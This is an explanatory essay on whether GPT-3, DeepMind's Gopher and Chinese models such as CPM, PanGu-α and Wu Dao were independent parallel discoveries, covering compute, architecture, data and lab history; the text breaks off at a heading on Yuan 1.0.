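# Large language models at rival labs, 2020 to 2022: were they a multiple discovery?

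## GPT-3 and the idea of multiple discovery

In May 2020, the American company OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, a large language model, which is a neural network that continues a text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers in a network that training adjusts. Over the next two years, DeepMind, Google, Meta, AI21 Labs, Naver, Anthropic and several Chinese groups trained their own large language models. Sociologists of science call it a multiple discovery when several groups reach the same result independently. Whether these models qualify depends on what each lab worked out for itself, when it began, and how much it took from OpenAI.

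### How a transformer language model works

A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and in GPT-3's encoding it averages about 0.7 of a word. To produce text, a program picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Many tasks can be done this way, because the text can contain a question and the most likely continuation may be the answer.

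GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Earlier recurrent networks had to process text in order because computing the state at each word required the state at the previous one. This made them slow, according to the tutorial *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022). A transformer language model instead uses self-attention. At each position, it calculates how much each earlier token matters and mixes in information from those tokens accordingly. During training it can do this for all positions in a passage at once, which suits chips built for parallel arithmetic. GPT-3 has 96 such layers and a context window of 2,048 tokens, the most it can take in at a time.

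Training starts from random parameters. The network receives a passage and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position. A score called the loss is higher the less probability the network gave to the tokens that actually came next. The training program uses calculus to find which direction to change each parameter to lower the loss, then shifts all the parameters slightly in those directions. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, with up to 3.2 million per update, or roughly 100,000 updates. Because the correct answer at each position is simply the next token in the passage, nobody has to label the data, and almost any written text can be used for training.

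### The GPT-3 recipe

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, started from the design of GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, and changed little except the size. In some layers, each position attends only to a band of nearby tokens, a way to reduce computation that OpenAI researchers had already developed for an earlier model.

About 60% of GPT-3's training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the rest from a collection of pages gathered by following links, two sets of books and English Wikipedia. Because raw Common Crawl is low in quality, the team trained a classifier to recognise pages resembling the better sources, kept mostly those, and removed near-duplicates. The team also drew on the better sources more often, so by the end of training the model had gone through Wikipedia 3.4 times but through less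 than half of the filtered Common Crawl. The network was too large for the memory of a single chip, and the team split it across many V100 graphics processors in a cluster that Microsoft provided.

### Counting training compute

Parameter counts alone say little about how much work went into a model. The usual measure is training compute, the total arithmetic of the training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a short formula gives a good estimate of it:

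C = 6ND

Here C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting. When a token passes forward through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to change the parameters requires a backward pass that costs about twice as much again, or four more. For GPT-3 the sum is

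6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP.

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP because they use the unrounded parameter count of 174.6 billion. Some papers state compute in petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training GPT-3 therefore took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is about ten years of work for a machine performing 10^15 operations per second.

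The table compares GPT-3 with a smaller model from the same paper and two earlier Google models, BERT-Large and T5-11B, using Brown and colleagues' calculations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Training compute (FLOP) | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 355 million | 250 billion | 6 | 5.33 × 10^20 | 6.2 |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1,000 billion | 3 | 3.30 × 10^22 | 382 |
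| GPT-3 13B | 12.85 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 2.31 × 10^22 | 268 |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 3,640 |

T5-11B has a 3 in the fourth column because it consists of two halves, one for reading the input and one for writing the output, and each token passes through only one of them. The formula is also approximate because it ignores the arithmetic of attention itself, which is typically under a tenth of the total for these models. Researchers also differ over which parameters to count in N. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), left out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions, whereas DeepMind's later work included them. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference. The choice makes little difference for a model as large as GPT-3.

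Comparing parameter counts across two kinds of network can cause a bigger error. A dense model, such as GPT-3, uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many alternative blocks, called "experts", and sends each token through only a few of them. For this kind of model, N in the formula has to be the number of parameters used for each token. A hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters that used 10 billion for each token would need about as much training compute per token as a dense model with 10 billion parameters.

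Dense transformers had grown from 213 million parameters in 2017 to 17 billion in Microsoft's Turing-NLG in early 2020, and researchers had already built mixture-of-experts models with 100 billion. Brown and colleagues therefore describe GPT-3 as ten times larger than any previous "non-sparse" model, which excludes mixture-of-experts models. Likewise, a headline about a rival with more parameters than GPT-3 means little unless the reader knows whether the rival was a dense or a mixture-of-experts model.

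### What the paper showed in May 2020

The standard way to use a language model in 2019 was to train it on general text and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on thousands of labelled examples of one task. Brown and colleagues tested how well a model could perform without fine-tuning. They wrote the task into the prompt, the text that the model had to continue, and did not change its parameters. The prompt contained only an instruction in the zero-shot setting, an instruction and one worked example in the one-shot setting, and as many examples as would fit, usually between 10 and 100, in the few-shot setting. For example, a few-shot prompt for translation could contain English sentences with their French translations, followed by one more English sentence for the model to translate.

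GPT-3's few-shot results were sometimes better than those of fine-tuned systems. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% with several. The best earlier system, which was fine-tuned and could search a store of documents, had scored 68.0%. On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 raised the record from 68.0% to 86.4%. People who tried to tell its short news articles from real ones were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. It did worse on Natural Questions, another question set, scoring 29.9% against 36.6% for a fine-tuned T5, and it struggled with tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

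The comparison across model sizes matters more to the history of the rival models than any single score. The team trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. On most tasks, results improved fairly smoothly with size, and larger models often benefited more from examples in the prompt. Arithmetic improved less smoothly. The 13-billion-parameter model got only about half of the two-digit additions right, while the full model got all of them right, along with 80.2% of the three-digit ones. The full model is unlikely to have memorized the answers, because the team searched the training text for its 2,000 three-digit additions and found 17.

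Brown and colleagues gave evidence that a known method kept improving at a scale nobody had tried with a dense model, and that the improvement was useful. They did not need a new kind of network, and few-shot learning was not entirely new. The paper's list of contributions credits Alec Radford with first showing it in language models, and GPT-2 had displayed it weakly.

### Multiples and singletons

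The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the study of parallel discovery its usual terms. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) used "multiples" for similar discoveries by scientists working independently of one another. A singleton is a discovery that happens only once. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku blog post on his work, Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiples, including those that look like singletons. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists of famous cases show only that multiples can happen, not how common they are.

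Calculus is the textbook example of multiple discovery. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each developed it in the seventeenth century, and they exchanged information about their methods in the 1670s. Leibniz's critics later accused him of borrowing, and Newton himself wrote a Royal Society report asserting his own priority. Historians now accept that the two men developed calculus independently. They had to establish what each man knew and when, because publication dates alone could not settle the question.

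Multiple discoveries need not be simultaneous. Henry Cavendish left many of his findings unpublished, and others rediscovered them after his death. Conversely, two results that appear in the same month are not a multiple discovery if one group had heard about the other's work.

A lab's result is "independent" here if the lab reached it without knowledge of the other group's result, whether from papers, staff or rumour. This is a demanding test in a field where researchers often change employers. Two teams that both read *Attention Is All You Need* in 2017 could still reach the same later result independently, much as Newton and Leibniz did after inheriting the same mathematics. Merton argues that such a shared inheritance makes multiples likely, because discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to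 the problem.

That thought is close to the idea of overdetermination. An outcome is overdetermined when it has several causes, each enough to bring it about, so that removing one would not have prevented it. Unlike independence, overdetermination depends on what would have happened otherwise, so either can hold without the other. A lab that copied GPT-3 in 2021 might have had the staff, chips and plans to build much the same model a year later anyway. Its model would not be independent, yet the arrival of such models may well have been overdetermined. Conversely, two labs might work in complete ignorance of each other but depend on the same type of chip. They would have produced a multiple discovery, but a shortage of that chip would have stopped them both.

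### What could be discovered in parallel

Asking whether other labs discovered GPT-3 independently raises several questions, because GPT-3 was a model, a method, the outcome of a bet, and an event with a date. A lab may have been independent in one of these respects and followed OpenAI in another.

The finished model is the narrowest level at which to look for a multiple discovery. GPT-3 is a set of 175 billion numbers produced by one training run, and no other lab would arrive at the same set. The run also differed slightly from the one OpenAI had intended, because a bug left some test questions in the training text and training cost too much to repeat. A parallel discovery at this level can only mean a model of similar ability, built with similar compute.

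Most ingredients of GPT-3's training recipe were public before May 2020, including the transformer, the GPT-2 design, the use of Common Crawl and ways of splitting a network across chips. A competent team could have put them together without seeing the GPT-3 paper. But the paper, published that month, also listed the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) for all eight of OpenAI's models. If a later model has exactly the same settings, its developers probably took them from the paper.

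The belief that a much larger model would be worth its cost is harder to trace. Researchers disputed it at the time. Brown and colleagues quote others who saw a gain of only 1.5% on LAMBADA from doubling model size, and concluded that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". Gwern Branwen, an independent writer sympathetic to scaling, admitted in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he too had expected the gains to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. He reported that researchers took remarkably little interest in the GPT-3 paper at first, and doubted that many organisations would change course because of it. At OpenAI, the belief came before the model. Kaplan and his colleague Sam McCandlish had predicted that a giant model would go on improving, and their scaling laws, formulas for how prediction error falls as models, data and compute grow, were public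 by January 2020. Another lab could have read those and made the same bet before GPT-3 existed. A bet made after May 2020, when labs could point to GPT-3 as a working example, is weaker evidence of independent judgment.

Timing is the last of the four. Even if someone was bound to build such a model, several labs would not necessarily do so within two years of one another. Computing power explains part of the clustering but perhaps not all. Branwen noted that GPT-3 took only about twice the compute that OpenAI had estimated for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. The two are not strictly comparable, because much of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into games against itself, which are easier to spread over many machines than training one enormous network. Still, at least one rival could pay for computation on nearly this scale well before 2020. Judging whether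 GPT-3 changed a lab's schedule requires the date when the lab committed people and chips to the project, which can be a year or more before publication.

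## DeepMind's Gopher, trained seven months after the GPT-3 paper

DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014, trained a larger model than GPT-3, called Gopher, in November and December 2020 (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021, *Scaling Language Models*). Gopher is dense, like GPT-3, so its 280 billion parameters are directly comparable with GPT-3's 175 billion. Training took 920 hours on 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips at a data centre in Georgia.

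DeepMind announced Gopher on 8 December 2021, eighteen months after the GPT-3 paper. By then AI21 Labs had published Jurassic-1, and Microsoft and Nvidia had announced Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters. But Gopher had finished training only seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Outsiders had no way of knowing this. In September 2021, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best scores that AI would reach on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. On average they expected 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Gopher, which scores 60.0%, had finished training nine months before they made these forecasts.

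Like GPT-3, Gopher learned from 300 billion tokens. The usual formula gives its training compute as

6 × 280 billion × 300 billion = 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP,

or 1.6 times GPT-3's. Rae and colleagues report a higher figure, 6.31 × 10^23, because they count the arithmetic the chips actually performed, including calculations repeated to save memory.

### GPT-2's design and GPT-3's settings

Gopher follows the design of GPT-2 with two changes, both taken from papers that other groups published in 2019.

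One change concerns normalisation. Inside a transformer, a list of numbers stands for each token, and in Gopher that list has 16,384 entries. The network rescales the list at every layer so that the numbers neither explode nor vanish on their way through. GPT-2 does this by subtracting the average of the list and then dividing by its spread. Gopher uses a simpler method called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction. It replaces each entry x_i with

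g_i × x_i / √((x_1² + x_2² + … + x_n²) / n),

where n is the length of the list and g_i is a scaling factor that the network learns.

The other change concerns word order, which self-attention ignores unless the designers supply it. GPT-2 adds numbers to each token to mark its position in the passage, but has none for positions beyond the end of its context window. Gopher instead uses the distance between two tokens when computing the attention between them. A distance of ten tokens means the same anywhere in a text, so DeepMind could run Gopher on passages longer than the 2,048 tokens used in training, which improved its predictions on articles and books.

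These changes are modest. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked at DeepMind, wrote in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) that Gopher's algorithmic details were very similar to those of the GPT series. The training settings are similar too. DeepMind trained five smaller models alongside Gopher, and one of them, with 7.1 billion parameters, closely matches a model in the GPT-3 paper.

| Setting | GPT-3 6.7B | Gopher family 7.1B | GPT-3 175B | Gopher 280B |
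|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 96 | 80 |
| Numbers per token | 4,096 | 4,096 | 12,288 | 16,384 |
| Attention heads | 32 | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Highest learning rate | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 1.2 × 10^-4 | 0.6 × 10^-4 | 0.4 × 10^-4 |
| Tokens per update | 2 million | 2 million | 3.2 million | 3 million, later 6 million |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Context window | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

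(Attention heads are parallel units within a layer, each computing its own pattern of attention.) The two smaller models match in every row. Their parameter counts differ mainly because DeepMind's treatment of word order adds some parameters to each layer. Engineers like powers of two, so 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token could be a coincidence. A learning rate of 1.2 × 10^-4 is a less obvious choice, and DeepMind's models with 117 million and 1.4 billion parameters also have the same highest learning rates as the OpenAI models nearest in size. DeepMind probably took these values from the GPT-3 paper. That would have been sensible, because a bad learning rate can ruin a run and DeepMind could train Gopher only once. But if it did, Gopher's final recipe was not independent of OpenAI's.

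### The training text

DeepMind borrowed much less for its data. It assembled its own collection, MassiveText, which contains 2.35 billion documents, or about 10.5 terabytes of text, nearly all in English.

| Part of MassiveText | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 506 billion | 48% |
| Books | 560 billion | 27% |
| C4 (a public set of filtered web pages) | 182 billion | 10% |
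| News | 676 billion | 10% |
| GitHub (computer code) | 422 billion | 3% |
| Wikipedia | 4 billion | 2% |

DeepMind chose not to filter web pages with a classifier, the method OpenAI had used, on the grounds that this could discriminate against some dialects and social groups. It filtered MassiveWeb with simple rules instead. For instance, a page had to contain between 50 and 100,000 words, have an average word length of 3 to 10 characters, and include at least two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with". Other rules removed repetitive pages. To remove near-copies, the team compared the 13-word sequences in different documents and, when two documents overlapped by more than 80%, deleted one at random.

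The team tested these choices on models with 1.4 billion parameters. The quality rules improved the models a lot, and removing duplicates improved them further. A model trained on the finished MassiveWeb beat models trained on C4 or on an open imitation of GPT-2's web data. The team tried seven ways of mixing the sources before choosing the shares in the table, which give books more weight than OpenAI did (27% against 16%).

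DeepMind collected Gopher's training text over several months of 2020. It took its copy of Wikipedia in October and gathered the web pages and code in November, the month training began. DeepMind therefore finished the training set well after the GPT-3 paper, though it may have started planning before the paper appeared.

### Splitting the model across 4,096 chips

Gopher was far too big to train on one chip. Each parameter took up 2 bytes, and Adam, the standard procedure for adjusting them, needed another 8 bytes per parameter for two running averages. For 280 billion parameters this comes to about 2.5 tebibytes, while a single TPUv3 core has 16 gibibytes of memory. Training therefore required at least 160 cores just to store the parameters and averages, with more memory needed for the calculations.

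DeepMind combined several known techniques to train Gopher. Google arranges its TPUv3 chips in pods of 1,024, with fast connections inside each pod. Within a pod, the chips in each group held slices of the same layers and exchanged partial results (model parallelism), while different groups worked on different passages and pooled their updates (data parallelism). Across pods, DeepMind used pipelining, in which one group of chips computes some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. It also divided Adam's running averages among the chips instead of storing full copies. To save memory, the chips discarded many intermediate results and recalculated them when the backward pass needed them. The recalculation took 17% of the chips' time.

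Researchers at Nvidia, Microsoft and Google had published the main methods for splitting a model across processors, so this part of the work owed little to GPT-3. Even OpenAI's training software would have been of limited use to DeepMind, because OpenAI had used Nvidia processors and DeepMind used Google's chips. DeepMind also made a mistake of its own by storing parameters in a 16-bit format, bfloat16, to save memory. Late analysis showed that many updates were too small to register in that format, so many parameters stayed unchanged over many steps, which made the model worse. The remedy, keeping a more precise copy of each parameter for the updates, came too late for Gopher.

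### Better at knowledge than at mathematics

Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks. Other language models, including GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and Megatron-Turing NLG, had published results on 124 of them, and Gopher beat the best of those results on 100 tasks, or 81%. That percentage depends partly on how one counts tasks, since more than three quarters of the 152 come from two sources: MMLU, whose 57 subjects each count as a task, and BIG-bench, a collection of tests by many contributors, which supplies another 62.

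The largest gains were in reading and academic knowledge. On MMLU, Gopher averaged 60.0%, against 43.9% for GPT-3 and an estimated 89.8% for human experts. On RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams, it answered 71.6% of the high-school questions correctly, compared with 46.8% for GPT-3. A smaller version of Gopher, with 7.1 billion parameters and trained on the same data, scored only 30.6%, so better data alone cannot explain the result.

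Gopher scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests. It got 57.1% on TriviaQA, compared with GPT-3's 71.2%, and 28.2% on Natural Questions, compared with 29.9%. In mathematics and logic, it often did only slightly better than earlier language models, or did worse. It got 23.7% on high-school mathematics, where the best earlier language model got 28.1% and guessing would yield 25%. Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was clearly more accurate than existing models on specialised subjects such as science and the humanities, but only equal or nearly equal to them in logical reasoning and mathematics.

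Because DeepMind trained all six models on the same data for the same number of tokens, it could also measure the effect of size. Gopher improved on the best of the smaller models by more than 25% on 79 tasks, by less on 57, and not at all on 16. The gains were smallest in mathematics, logic and common sense. The team concluded that scale alone was unlikely to lead to breakthroughs in some kinds of reasoning.

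DeepMind found much the same pattern as OpenAI, but with different data, different chips and its own software. Gopher therefore confirmed that the gains from scale did not depend on some peculiarity of OpenAI's set-up. This confirmed a published result and was not an independent discovery, since Rae and colleagues themselves write that GPT-3 had achieved the predicted gains from scale in practice.

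### The researcher who came from OpenAI

The best evidence that DeepMind was already scaling up language models before GPT-3 comes from Geoffrey Irving, the last-named author of the Gopher paper, who joined DeepMind from OpenAI in October 2019. He later told an outside researcher that people who worked on Gopher had started this scaling soon after he arrived, more than half a year before the GPT-3 paper appeared. In the same exchange he said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push".

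Irving gave AI safety as the reason for the early work. He had helped develop debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judges between them. Each system has a reason to expose the other's errors, and the hope is that this would let people supervise systems whose work they cannot check unaided. Related proposals break a hard question into smaller parts that a person can assess. All of these proposals need models that can follow and produce human argument, so a safety researcher could want a much larger language model without caring about beating OpenAI.

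DeepMind's conduct fits this account. Rae and colleagues call safety a central motivation, and they spent part of the project turning Gopher into a conversational partner. They prompted it with a description of a respectful and helpful character, then compared the result with a version of Gopher trained on a further 5 billion tokens of dialogue. Across 1,400 ratings, people showed no preference. Other DeepMind researchers used Gopher to write questions that would provoke the conversational version into behaving badly, and the lab later built an assistant called Sparrow. The public announcement, *Language modelling at scale* (Rae, Irving and Weidinger, 2021), again linked language models to debate and similar schemes, and presented Gopher alongside a separate study of the risks of such models.

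Irving's testimony suggests that DeepMind may have been heading for a large model anyway and still have reached it sooner because of OpenAI. If the lab had begun scaling up by early 2020 for its own purposes, it might well have built something like Gopher without ever seeing the GPT-3 paper, which favours overdetermination. But an early start can mean a few researchers training moderately large models, and a project needs an "organizational push" to get from there to a five-week run on 4,096 chips. Irving did not specify whether the push came from the paper itself, advance word of it or the later publicity, but in each case GPT-3 would have affected the project's timing or size.

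His move between the labs creates a further difficulty. Irving had led a group at OpenAI called the Reflection Team, according to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*. He also co-wrote a 2019 paper on training language models from human preferences with Tom Brown, Alec Radford and Dario Amodei, who all later co-wrote the GPT-3 paper. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled sketching out a disagreement with Amodei on blackboards in 2018 or 2019. Amodei thought that a model trained to behave well would still behave well when scaled up, and Irving was less sure. They were arguing about safety, but both assumed that people would scale such models up.

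Knowledge that new staff bring from a rival lab also counts against independence. There is no evidence that Irving brought confidential results from OpenAI, and it is unclear how much of GPT-3 existed when he left, because the GPT-3 paper does not date its training run. He also did not bring a finished engineering recipe, since he was one of two people credited with the low-precision training that went wrong. He almost certainly knew from his time at OpenAI, though, that leading researchers there expected larger language models to be much more capable. His early project therefore shows that DeepMind's interest began before the GPT-3 paper, but not that it was independent of OpenAI, because Irving had come from there.

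DeepMind had the expertise in-house to build Gopher, so the model can't be attributed to one recruit. Jack Rae, the paper's first author, had worked at DeepMind on neural networks with large external memories before he led Gopher, according to AI Engineer's *Jack Rae*. Dozens of other staff built the data and software. It is harder to establish whether DeepMind's leaders would have spent so much on language without an outside example.

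### Why DeepMind did not go first

Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and then chief executive, had long doubted that language was a promising route to general intelligence. DeepMind's original business plan listed the idea "that language is intelligence expressed" among mistaken but influential hypotheses, according to an excerpt in UX Magazine from *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026). The book is a biography of Hassabis that draws on conversations with him in the years after ChatGPT's release.

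Hassabis gave Mallaby two reasons for his scepticism. The first was the grounding problem. A system may learn that the word "dog" goes with the word "legs" without being able to connect either to anything in the world. He thought someone who had read all of Wikipedia but never picked up a glass would not really understand weight. He expected machines to need experience, through a robot's body or a simulated world, and DeepMind's work on games suited that view. His second reason was the apparent variety of human life. He would once have guessed that describing all possible human behaviour took something like 10^50 bits, far more than anyone could write down. He came to believe that the roughly 14 trillion words on the internet covered most of it.

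These recollections date from after ChatGPT's success and may make the change of mind seem tidier than it was. They also don't explain why DeepMind went ahead with Gopher in 2020. Hassabis now says that language models acquire some grounding from the people who rate their answers, but neither GPT-3 nor Gopher had any such feedback in its original training. His doubts did not stop the project, and he is listed on the paper as an author and research adviser. But they do make it less likely that DeepMind's leadership would have put thousands of chips into a language model at the same date on its own initiative. Disdain for OpenAI's methods may have added to the reluctance. In a passage quoted in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Mallaby writes that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as driven by engineering and brute force.

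In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay written after ChatGPT came out, a former DeepMind researcher looked for the answer in the organisation more than in its chief executive. The essay assumes that DeepMind had the technical ability and the resources, and argues that it lacked a suitable target. DeepMind had made its name on problems with a clear end point, such as winning at Go or predicting the shapes of proteins, but nobody could say in advance how low a language model's prediction error had to fall to count as a success. The work was also mostly engineering, which academic reviewers tend to dismiss as lacking novelty, so a lab that valued papers in elite journals had little reason to invest heavily in it. In 2019 the work could easily have failed, and OpenAI was more willing to take that risk because it valued engineers highly and still had something to prove.

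This is one insider's interpretation, and it leaves out the early scale-up that Irving described, but it fits what happened next well. The GPT-3 paper removed most of the obstacles on the essay's list at once. It gave DeepMind scores to beat, settings to start from and evidence that the money would not be wasted. Gopher was in training about six months later.

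## Wu Dao, PanGu and other Chinese models

On 1 December 2020, while DeepMind was still training Gopher in private, a team from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released CPM, a Chinese language model. By August 2022, Chinese groups had announced at least four dense models with more than 100 billion parameters. They published much sooner after training than DeepMind did, and they openly acknowledged GPT-3's influence.

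### CPM and Wu Dao 1.0

BAAI opened as a non-profit institute in November 2018, eighteen months before the GPT-3 paper, with financial backing from China's Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing. It brings together academics from Tsinghua, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with senior people from companies such as Baidu and ByteDance. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023), a survey of 26 models from 2020 to 2022, describes BAAI as apparently China's most ambitious effort aimed explicitly at artificial general intelligence.

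Its first language model was small. CPM had 2.6 billion parameters, about one sixty-seventh of GPT-3's number. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *CPM*, gave two reasons why GPT-3 was hard to use for Chinese: its training text was 93% English, and OpenAI had not released its parameters. They trained CPM on 100 gigabytes of Chinese text, using 64 Nvidia V100 processors for two weeks. The run consisted of 20,000 updates, each on 3,072 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 63 billion tokens in all. The usual formula gives

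6 × 2.6 billion × 63 billion = 9.8 × 10^20 FLOP,

roughly 1/320 of GPT-3's training compute.

CPM has 32 layers, 32 attention heads and 2,560 numbers per token, the same as the 2.7-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 paper. The team changed what Chinese seemed to require. Earlier Chinese models had usually split text into single characters, which loses the meaning of multi-character words, so CPM's vocabulary also includes whole words. As with OpenAI's models, larger versions did better. On a test of choosing a passage's missing idiom from ten options, the three sizes of CPM scored 43%, 52% and 69% without any training on the task.

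In March 2021 BAAI launched Wu Dao 1.0, a family of models. CPM became its Chinese text generator under the name Wen Yuan. The new models included WenLan, which linked images to text and had 1 billion parameters, and Wen Hui, a text model with 11.3 billion. All of the models were much smaller than GPT-3.

### PanGu-α and Huawei's chips

PanGu-α, which appeared on 26 April 2021 with 207 billion parameters, was the first Chinese dense model as large as GPT-3. Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL), a state-sponsored lab in Shenzhen, led the team, with Huawei and Peking University as partners, according to PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction*. Even so, people often call it Huawei's model.

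Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) write in *PanGu-α* that they chose a next-token transformer "Inspired by GPT-3 and our preliminary experiments". Much like the CPM team, they say they built their model because OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-3 and had trained it mainly on English. They also copied OpenAI's method of training a classifier to reject poor web pages. Their one notable change to the network was an extra layer at the top that uses the next token's position to determine which parts of the preceding text matter for predicting it.

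The hardware and software were a different matter. The team used 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend 910 processors and MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training neural networks. Huawei had launched both in August 2019, before GPT-3. Storing the model took about 750 gigabytes, while a single processor had only 30 to 40, so the team had to divide the work:

- It cut the 64 layers into 16 stages of four layers each.
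- It split the calculations in each stage among 8 processors.
- It ran 16 copies of this arrangement on different passages and pooled their updates.

Multiplying 16 by 8 by 16 gives the 2,048 processors. MindSpore automated much of the work of dividing the computation among them. A programmer marked how to slice each operation, and the software worked out which results the processors had to exchange. DeepMind combined the same principles for Gopher, but the PanGu team had to implement them on different chips and in different code.

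The training text includes web pages from as late as December 2020, so the team finished its corpus at least seven months after the GPT-3 paper and probably did the full-size run in the first months of 2021. These dates do not show when the partners decided to build the model.

It is also unclear how long they trained it. Ding and Xiao report that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, which gives

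6 × 207 billion × 40 billion = 5.0 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 16% of GPT-3's training compute. But the settings in the PanGu-α paper include 260,000 updates, half with a batch size of 2,048 and half with 1,024. If those are passages of 1,024 tokens, the total is 409 billion tokens, and PanGu-α used 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3.

The lower figure is more likely. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the server maker Inspur, gives a compute figure for PanGu-α that implies just over 40 billion tokens. The PanGu-α team called its models "still under-trained" and published few-shot scores only for the versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. In September 2021, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a paper on the Korean model HyperCLOVA, still described the 207-billion-parameter PanGu-α as ongoing work. The 260,000 updates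 may be a schedule the team never completed.

The smaller versions showed that OpenAI's findings carried over to Chinese text and Huawei chips. On WebQA, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave exactly the right answer 5% of the time with no examples in the prompt and 31% of the time with eight. It beat the smaller model on nearly all tasks that required writing an answer, but did slightly worse on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, which GPT-3 had also struggled with.

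*PanGu-Bot* (2022) describes two dialogue models derived from PanGu-α. Although PanGu-α was trained on Huawei's hardware, the larger dialogue model was trained on 32 Nvidia V100s, which took about five and a half days.

### Wu Dao 2.0 and its 1.75 trillion parameters

BAAI announced Wu Dao 2.0 in June 2021 and gave its size as 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao show that it was another family of models, although English-language reports called it the largest language model ever trained and implied that one system could do everything from writing text to predicting how proteins fold.

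| Member of Wu Dao 2.0 | Purpose | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CPM-2 | Chinese and English text | 11 billion (dense) and 198 billion (mixture-of-experts) |
| WenLan 2.0 | Linking images and text | 5.3 billion |
| CogView | Making images from descriptions | 4 billion |
| M6 (with Alibaba) | Images and text | 100 billion in March 2021 (mixture-of-experts), more in later versions |

No paper clearly describes a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so outsiders could not assess what it could do or how much it had been trained. At its 2021 conference, BAAI claimed that the Wu Dao family had set records on nine international benchmarks, and compared it with GPT-3 and other Western models. Ding and Xiao warn that scores on some tests may not be comparable, because the developers may have worded their prompts differently.

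Wu Dao's 1.75 trillion parameters would not be comparable to GPT-3's 175 billion even if a paper described the model. Wu and colleagues list Wu Dao among the mixture-of-experts models and say that a single expert in such models has up to 10 billion parameters. If each token passed through 10 billion of Wu Dao's parameters, training would take about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token. GPT-3 needed 1.05 × 10^12, more than seventeen times as much.

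A later model in Alibaba's M6 series gives a real example. M6-10T, from October 2021, had 10 trillion parameters, 57 times as many as GPT-3. According to Ding and Xiao, Alibaba trained it on 512 V100s in 10 days. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan*, put the V100's top speed at 125 trillion operations per second. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, so the run can have taken at most

512 × 125 trillion × 864,000 = 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

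That ceiling is less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute, and the actual figure must be lower because no real training run keeps its processors at top speed. Ding and Xiao estimate M6-10T's compute at a tenth of the ceiling.

Chinese researchers were aware of the difference between mixture-of-experts and dense models. Wu and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet applied a mixture-of-experts model to zero-shot or few-shot tasks, the kind of tasks that had made GPT-3 famous. Sun and colleagues doubted that such models had yet outperformed dense ones, and both teams built dense models instead.

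### Yuan 1.0

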